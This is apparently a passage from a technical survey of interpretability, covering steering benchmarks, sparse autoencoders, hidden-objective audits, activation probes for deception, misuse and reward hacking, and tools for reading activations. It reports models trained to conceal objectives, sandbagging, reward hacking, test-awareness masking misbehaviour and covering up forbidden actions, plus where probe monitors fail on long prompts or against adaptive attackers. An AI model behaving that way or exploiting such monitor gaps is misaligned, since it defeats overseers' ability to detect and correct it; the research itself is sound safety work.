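| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
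| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but nearly the worst at steering. This fits the earlier argument that correcting for noise helps with reading an activation but not with changing it. Similarly, using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

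Detection scores are weaker evidence than they may seem. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so most of the task can be done without activations. The differences among the top three methods were also not statistically significant.

The steering result is more informative. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger model than on the smaller one. The 1.07 score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 from its own implementation on the 9B model.

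### Later results on AxBench

Some of the SAEs' poor results came from the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output, and finds that few do both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE steering score on the 9B model.

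Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead, matching SAE features to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of these sites, SAE steering scored about the same as the published LoRA result, but prompting still scored much higher. Filtering features by their effect on the output improved results only modestly, so the two papers disagree about what had limited SAEs. Part of the gain came from easier concepts, since tags such as "baseball" are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting also improved with these tags.

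In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a method that edits activations overtook prompting on at least part of the benchmark, with higher reported scores at layer 20 of both models. The method imitates the changes that a steering prompt makes to the activations. This may be a good way to control a model, but it is weak evidence that each concept has one direction that a researcher can simply add.

Researchers have also criticised what AxBench measures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained and are not organised by domain. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only in relevance and fluency, so a vector that damaged the model's arithmetic could still score well. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge also makes mistakes, giving a concept score of zero to some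 answers that matched the label.

### Do proxy measures predict usefulness?

Developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually report how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, which is a proxy for how useful it is. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including practical ones such as removing knowledge from a model. Better scores on the proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

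The main example is Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, which discourages feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the proxies, so a researcher choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would have rejected them. But they were much better at keeping concepts separate, and their lead grew with dictionary size.

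### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, unlike in the tests so far, investigators aren't told which concept or task to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a model with the same objective to test natural language autoencoders.

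Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The game shows that an audit with enough access can work, but not how much the activations contributed, because every team that had the weights also had the data. One game with four teams is also too little evidence to rank methods.

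Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger successor, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as sycophancy, and doesn't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that had other models write varied prompts for the target. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent, so a method's score in isolation may not predict its value in an audit.

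SAEs therefore perform very differently depending on the test. They did worse than raw coordinates in MIB and far worse than prompting in AxBench, but in an audit they helped a team find an objective that nobody had named. Researchers are given the concept and labelled examples in MIB and AxBench, but neither in an audit. This difference fits Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

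### When the analyst has read the answer

Researchers can also test a method on a circuit that others have already explained. Haklay and colleagues did this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each one does, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. A second model, GPT-5, compared its explanations with the published ones.

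The agent ran an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its answers came fairly close to the experts'. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well. Comparing only final answers does not measure the agent's better research process, such as testing whether a head that handles people's names also handles companies.

A more serious problem was also that Claude, when asked about the indirect-object circuit without being given any experimental results, could list the heads by layer and number, along with their published roles. GPT-5 showed signs of familiarity with the circuit too. Claude's familiarity was easy to miss because it had not mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to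 the published one.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing shuffled results with the real ones. Accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent used the evidence. It is less clear why accuracy held steady before that, since the agent might have discounted the shuffled results or filled the gaps from memory. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help to separate these explanations.

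The published answers can also be wrong. Besides the mislabelled "previous-token head" mentioned earlier, several heads in the box-tracking circuit did not consistently behave as the original paper described. An agent would lose marks for correcting such a label.

Haklay and colleagues tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so they used the size of that change as the distance between heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups, on average, between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also agreed more closely with the experts'. But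 the measure tests only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads perfectly would score just as well if it described every group wrongly.

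## Probes and activation readings in audits and live monitoring

Using a probe to monitor a model is easier than using one to explain the model's behavior. If a probe's score reliably separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, a developer can use it to block requests or alert a reviewer, even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. But the score has to stay reliable on live traffic, which differs from the data used to fit the probe and keeps changing.

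Developers like probes mainly because they need little computation. The alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which can double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates in its residual stream, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters.

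### Labelling deception

MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2024 sleeper-agent detector worked without any account of how the model recognised its trigger. But other researchers had trained the misbehaviour into the model, so it was known which prompts to label as bad. Nobody has such labels for deception that arises on its own.

For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had to construct their own training examples. According to Bajwa and Poesio, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of conversations that differ only in the system prompt, which tells the assistant to be either honest or deceptive. In Bajwa and Poesio's reconstruction, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins a true answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as",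 but the text stops before the end, so neither conversation contains a lie. The probe receives only the activations at the words of the unfinished answer, because those at the system prompt would reveal the label. Any difference between the activations in the two conversations is supposed to reflect whether the model intends to finish the sentence truthfully or falsely.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on quite different material, including responses from models that conceal insider trading and models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. Of the methods they compared, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, but the methods performed about equally well at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

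With instructed pairs, the probe could be detecting the unusual instruction rather than deception. A model that follows an instruction to deceive may also be in a different state from one that deceives without being told to.

The test data also raise the problem of what counts as a deceptive answer, which Bajwa and Poesio's two test sets define differently. In the first, built from 27 scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions contain exactly the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. In the second, built from 371 role-playing scenarios, the background stays the same and the answers differ. A probe could do well on the first set by detecting traces of the scenario, and on the second by recognising answers that sound false. Neither set's labels record whether the model represented its own answer as false. It is also unclear whether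 a model that plays a lying character is itself lying.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of intent by classifying the situation instead. They called an interaction high-stakes if the text indicated that the model's actions or outputs could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice.

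The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples. The early examples relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers varied the tone, length, language and style, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. They then fitted probes to layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and tool use. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used roughly a millionth of the compute.

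The probe would perform worse in use than that AUROC suggests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probes caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40%, which are acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look.

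The tests were also easier than live traffic in that McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o, which labelled them, rated as ambiguous or was unsure about. GPT-4o had labelled the training data too, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. Human annotators agreed substantially with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than they agreed with one another, though their disagreement also shows how fuzzy the concept is.

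A single word could still cause the probe to misclassify a request. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe's performance, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted monitor.

### Rare harm and false alarms

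McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, but harmful exchanges may be very rare in a real service. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 was bad, a detector that caught 90% of bad prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones raised over 100 false alarms for every true one.

A second classifier that needs more compute can recheck the exchanges the probe flags. The table covers a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. It assumes that the probe and the classifier both have the error rates from that example, unless the table lists different ones, and that their errors are independent.

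| System | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Exchanges the costly classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Probe, then classifier | 81 | 100 | 10,089 |
| Looser probe (catches 99%, 10% false alarms), then classifier | 89 | 1,000 | 100,089 |
| Classifier alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers call this arrangement a cascade. Rechecking cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, although the more compute-intensive classifier reads only 1% of the traffic. It also causes nine harmful exchanges to be missed, because an exchange must now score above two thresholds before anyone acts on it. Lowering the probe's threshold recovers most of them, but at the same error rate the classifier then passes on ten times as many false alarms.

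The calculation assumes that the probe and the classifier make independent errors, which may not be true. For example, both can misclassify a network defender's request as an attack, and then the second check helps less. There is some evidence that the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a small language-model monitor worked better than using either alone, even when the monitor was the worse of the two.

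The cascade sent the monitor the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and monitor's scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, rechecking 40% of cases worked as well as having the monitor read everything. Choosing cases near the median suits a test set that is half high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so a developer has to set explicit thresholds instead.

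### Gemini and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect when users ask Gemini, Google's main language model, for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In their experiments, training probes on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory. They therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

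Mean pooling, which averages a probe's scores across all tokens, can't detect a short harmful request in a very long prompt. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens with another 100 harmless tokens averages 2, so the probe flags it. The same request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens averages −0.999, so the probe misses it. Attention pooling can give the harmful tokens more weight, but the small weights on several hundred thousand harmless tokens can still add up to more than the large weights on the harmful ones.

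Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to fire by accident. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The actual probe has ten attention heads, each with its own scores and weights. A single odd token is now less likely to trigger an alarm, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't keep the probe from detecting a harmful passage.

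The table gives Google's own figures. The long harmless prompts are coding requests padded with whole code repositories, more than 900,000 tokens on average.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
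| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Highest-scoring token per head | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The selected probe fixes most of the problem with long prompts but helps little with attacks spread over several turns, which the language model still detects clearly better. Relying on the highest-scoring token can fail badly. A 20-head version of the highest-token probe raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

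The last column averages the error rates on nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the developers want to block very few ordinary requests. The attention probe therefore has an overall error of 3.53% even though it missed seven out of eight long attacks. The weighting is reasonable for a live service, but a developer who looked only at the overall error wouldn't notice the missed attacks.

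Kramár and colleagues' published figures don't support their claim that one of their other probes outperformed all the language models. That probe's weighted error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The selected probe did have a lower false alarm rate than Flash on harmless questions about cybersecurity (6.71% compared with 14.09%).

The case for probes is stronger when they are combined with Flash. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. It had a lower error rate than either alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and it could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by this work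 in public versions of Gemini.

### The probe in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic reached a similar design but started from its Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data is synthetic and generated from a written set of rules. The 2025 version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first made the system more robust by having one classifier judge the model's reply together with the user's request, which increased compute use by half.

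In a cascade without probes, a small language model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so it accounted for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total. Replacing the small model with a linear probe therefore removes most of the compute, while making the larger model more efficient would have saved little.

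This probe scores the reply while the model is still writing it, which complicates training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't be trained to classify that opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues used a loss that puts most weight on the tokens that matter most for the classification. They also averaged the scores over a sliding window during training, so that one token with an unusually high score can't get a whole exchange classified as harmful.

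In the final system, the probe screens every exchange, and a combination of the probe and a language-model classifier judges the ones it flags. The combination was more robust than either part alone, apparently because the probe picks up signals that the external classifier misses. According to Anthropic's own measurements, the system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without probes. When Anthropic ran the system silently on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

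That is 500 flags per million exchanges. If 100 of those million exchanges were harmful, as in the invented example, at least 400 of the flags would be false even if the system caught every harmful exchange. A low flag rate also doesn't measure missed cases, since a monitor that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. Deliberate evasion is still a risk for all such monitors. In over 1,700 hours of trying to break Anthropic's system, no one found a way to get fully detailed answers to all eight test questions, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

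### Reward hacking

Developers can also run probes on their own models during training and testing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. The company's researchers examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

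Those rates depend on a broad definition, which covers copying a solution from memory when the instructions say to solve the problem and appears to cover reasoning about hidden tests. A reader who assumes it covers only the use of stolen answers would expect much lower rates.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic code examples, then searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along it. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general. This doesn't show that the direction causes the hacking, and a model merely discussing the subject might also score high. The word "know" in the title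 is therefore too strong for this evidence.

Goodfire reports that its probes work well on data outside their training set and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable. But hacking is common enough here that most alarms should be correct. If 500,000 of a million runs involve hacking, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 450,000 true alarms and only 5,000 false ones. Developers could use these alarms to pause a run in progress, or to find and repair the tasks that encourage cheating.

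### Evaluation awareness in system cards

Alignment tests are less useful if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this problem in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

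This is one of the clearest cases of activation analysis changing the result of an audit. Without that analysis, Anthropic might have taken the 0% at face value. The 8% is harder to interpret without a comparison with control vectors, and the steering only partly removed the awareness. The figure also doesn't predict how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because it comes from a steered model in an artificial scenario.

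Awareness of being tested also doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to check) that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests kept some value for comparing models. OpenAI studied behaviour rather than activations, but the finding suggests that steering a model to remove awareness could shift a test result in either direction.

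In 2026, Anthropic added natural language autoencoders to its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model, without saying so, was aware it was being tested. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Cases like the Sonnet 4.5 audit persuaded Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its approach. After years of trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, the team announced in December 2025 that it would work directly on practical safety problems instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for the change. Rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities, and near-complete understanding of a network still seemed far off.

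The team had also concluded that it was measuring progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from tasks with a clear measure of success, such as its test of SAE probes on harmful requests, which gave disappointing results. The team now wants every project to have such a "proxy task", chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. The announcement also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025) made this point in a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

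One commenter on the announcement objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress is incremental. The team claims only that more researchers should take the practical route, not that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop.

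Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think and generalise at other levels of description.

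Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what models now do than with disappointing methods. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, but this may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

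Activation monitors used for these reasons must do more than the probes for Gemini or high-stakes conversations. Those probes detect things that a careful reader could find in the text, and their advantage is that they use less compute. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. If some can, labels will be hard to get, because people can't label a state that never appears in the text. Researchers would have to train the behaviour into a model, as with the sleeper agents, or instruct the model to produce it, as with the deception probes, and then test whether the probe also works on a model that nobody trained or told to misbehave.

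## Software that gives access to activations

Every method described so far needs software that can read the activation at a named point in a model's computation, change it if necessary, and let the run continue. The basic tool is a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches that point. PyTorch, the software library that most open language models use, has hooks built in.

The code below repeats the patching experiment on the Colosseum and the Louvre, using GPT-2 small. It copies one MLP's output at the landmark's last token from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. The variables `clean` and `changed` hold the tokenised prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

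```python
mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp
saved = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output[:, -3].clone()

def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -3] = saved["mlp"]
    return output

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(save)
model(**clean)
handle.remove()

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(patch)
patched_logits = model(**changed).logits
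handle.remove()
```

Python counts from zero, so `h[5]` is the sixth layer. The index `-3` means the third token from the end, which is the last token of the landmark's name in both prompts, regardless of the name's length. `save` only reads the activation, while `patch` returns a new value that PyTorch passes to the rest of the model in place of the original. The control run is the same call on `changed` without a hook. Without the last line, the hook would also patch every later run, including the controls.

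### The same experiment in TransformerLens and NNsight

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, gives each useful place in the model a name. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a hook point as a small module that returns its input unchanged, so that it has no effect until somebody attaches a function to it. In the current version, the experiment looks like this:

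```python
place = "blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in")

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -3] = cache[place][:, -3]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Louvre is in", fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
```

The first call runs the clean prompt and saves the activation at every hook point. The second attaches `patch` for one run and then removes it, so the researcher can't accidentally leave it attached.

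The patching example in the library's documentation replaces the residual stream after one layer at all positions. Everything the model computes after that layer then matches the clean run, so the model gives the clean answer whichever layer the researcher chooses. The example shows how to use the function, but the researcher can't use it to locate anything without using the position index to restrict the patch to particular positions.

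NNsight, a library from 2024, lets researchers write the intervention as if the activation were an ordinary variable:

```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    clean_mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -3].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre is in"):
    model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -3] = clean_mlp
    patched_logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

NNsight executes the code in each block while the model runs, and `save()` keeps a value after the run ends. The code must access values in the order the model computes them, so a block can't read layer 10 and then layer 3.

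### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Most researchers download open models through Transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains an implementation of each architecture. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens instead loaded the downloaded weights into a single transformer implementation of their own, which covered every supported architecture. A researcher could therefore write an experiment once and run it on GPT-2, Llama or any other supported model.

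Larson (2026), the main maintainer of TransformerLens, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding each new architecture took a lot of work and that any difference between the library's version and Hugging Face's could cause bugs. By version 2.0, the library covered only about two dozen model families. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so anyone who had studied those models with an earlier version had studied slightly different ones.

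Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps Hugging Face's implementation. An adapter for each architecture records which parts of the original code correspond to the embedding, attention blocks, MLPs and other components, and attaches hook points to them. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. It dropped some features, such as the old option for spreading a model over several GPUs.

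NNsight wraps the original models and keeps their names for internal parts, which differ between models. The list of layers is at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts standard names, so `model.mlps_output[5]` refers to the MLP output of layer 5 in more than 50 model variants.

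A wrapper can still break when the code underneath it changes. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models have returned an array of activations instead of a tuple with that array as its first entry. A hook that adds a steering vector to `output[0]` used to steer the whole batch of prompts. Now `output[0]` holds only the first prompt's activations, so the hook steers only that prompt and raises no error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp avoids the problem by always returning the array.

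### Interventions written as configurations

Researchers can also specify an intervention in a configuration instead of writing code for it. With pyvene, a library from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), they list the layer, the component and the type of intervention, and the library applies it. The intervention can have trainable parts, such as the directions that distributed alignment search learns. *vLLM Hook*, a plug-in from IBM, likewise takes a configuration file that specifies which activations to save or change.

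A configuration is easy to publish with a paper, and another group can load it without working out what the original hook functions do. Ordinary code is more convenient when the next step depends on a value just read from the model, for example when a hook should steer only if a probe's score is above a threshold.

### Fast engines and remote machines

Access to activations is of little use if the model runs too slowly. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens. This would take nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, but about 28 hours at 30,000 tokens per second. The higher speed requires an inference server, software designed to generate text for many users at once.

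Inference servers are fast partly because they process tokens from many requests together, but this makes hooks harder to write. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute for the open-source server vLLM, has to track which tokens belong to which request. Suppose three requests contribute 5, 3 and 1 tokens to a batch. The activations at a layer then form an array of nine rows, and the second request has rows 5 to 7, counting from zero. If steering is enabled only for that request, the plug-in must add the steering vector only to those three rows. *vLLM-Lens* also lets requests in the same batch use different probes or steering vectors.

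vLLM-Lens's developers timed several tools on 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, while saving one layer's residual stream. In their test, vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 11 times as fast as NNsight's version for vLLM and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations. The developers had tuned their plug-in on the cluster used for the test but mostly ran the other tools with default settings. A development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. The differences may therefore reflect the versions tested more than the tools' designs.

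The plug-in also works on very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing conversations on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. The plug-in's main limitation is that it gives access only to the residual stream.

interp-engine offers more places to read and write. Neuronpedia built it on vLLM to run the tools on its own website and released it in August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports 34 standard hook points across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, he gives two speed figures, both Neuronpedia's own. Throughput was over 40 times that of Hugging Face's library, but a demonstration that generated text with Jacobian lens readings ran only about 7 times as fast. Researchers who work on one prompt at a time may see gains closer to the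 second figure.

vLLM also has a built-in way to save activations from selected layers to files. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* calls this a real step forward but presents DMX's own tool as covering more kinds of activation and more places in the model.

Researchers without the hardware to run a large model can run experiments on another group's machines. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, before counting activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts this model and others for researchers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NNsight turns an experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which executes the graph on the hosted model. Many researchers can therefore share one copy of the model while applying different interventions.

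### Settings that change the activations

Two tools can load the same weights and produce the same next-token probabilities but return different activations. The main example is weight processing, which TransformerLens applied by default until version 3.0.

One step folds layer normalisation into the weights that follow it. Layer normalisation subtracts an activation's mean $\bar h$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. If the next operation has weights $W$ and constant $b$, then

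$$W\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar h}{s} + \beta\Big) + b \;=\; W'\,\frac{h - \bar h}{s} + b', \qquad W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \quad b' = b + W\beta$$

The result is the same, but an activation read between the two operations no longer includes $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

A second step centres the residual stream. *Further Comments*, a set of notes on the library, gives the reason. Every component that reads from the stream first subtracts the mean, so the mean never affects the computation. TransformerLens therefore adjusted the weights so that each block's output had a mean of zero. An activation of $(3, 1, 2)$ becomes $(1, -1, 0)$. A probe with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ scores the first at 4 and the second at 0, so a probe fitted with centred weights can fail on uncentred ones even though the model hasn't changed in any way that matters. The activation's length also drops, from 3.7 to 1.4,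 which changes what a given steering strength means. (This step works only if the normalisation subtracts the mean. Llama and many other recent models use a variant that doesn't.)

The third step centres the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. This leaves the probabilities and the difference between any two logits unchanged, but it can change the apparent effect of a patch on a single logit. Suppose a patch lowers the raw logit of "Paris" from 12 to 10 and the average logit from 3 to 1. The centred logit is 9 in both runs, so a researcher who uses centred logits would see no effect on "Paris", while one who uses raw logits would see a drop of 2.

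TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for studying the length of residual-stream vectors, but not for comparing logits with Hugging Face's. A script moved from version 2 to version 3 may return different activations without raising an error, so a paper should report the version and settings along with the layer.

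A head's attention probabilities form a square table with one row and one column per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the tables for GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 144 million entries in total. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute each head's output without storing the whole table, so a hook cannot read it. Researchers who want the probabilities must switch to the slower "eager" implementation. Some TransformerLens adapters do this automatically, while nnterp requires an explicit setting. nnterp finds the probabilities by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, and Dumas warns that a new release could break this by renaming the variable.

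Numerical precision can also affect results. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 100, it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 100 has no effect. Rounding errors also depend on the order of additions, which can change with the number of prompts in a batch. Researchers who measure small effects should therefore run the patched and control prompts at the same batch size and precision, preferably 32-bit.

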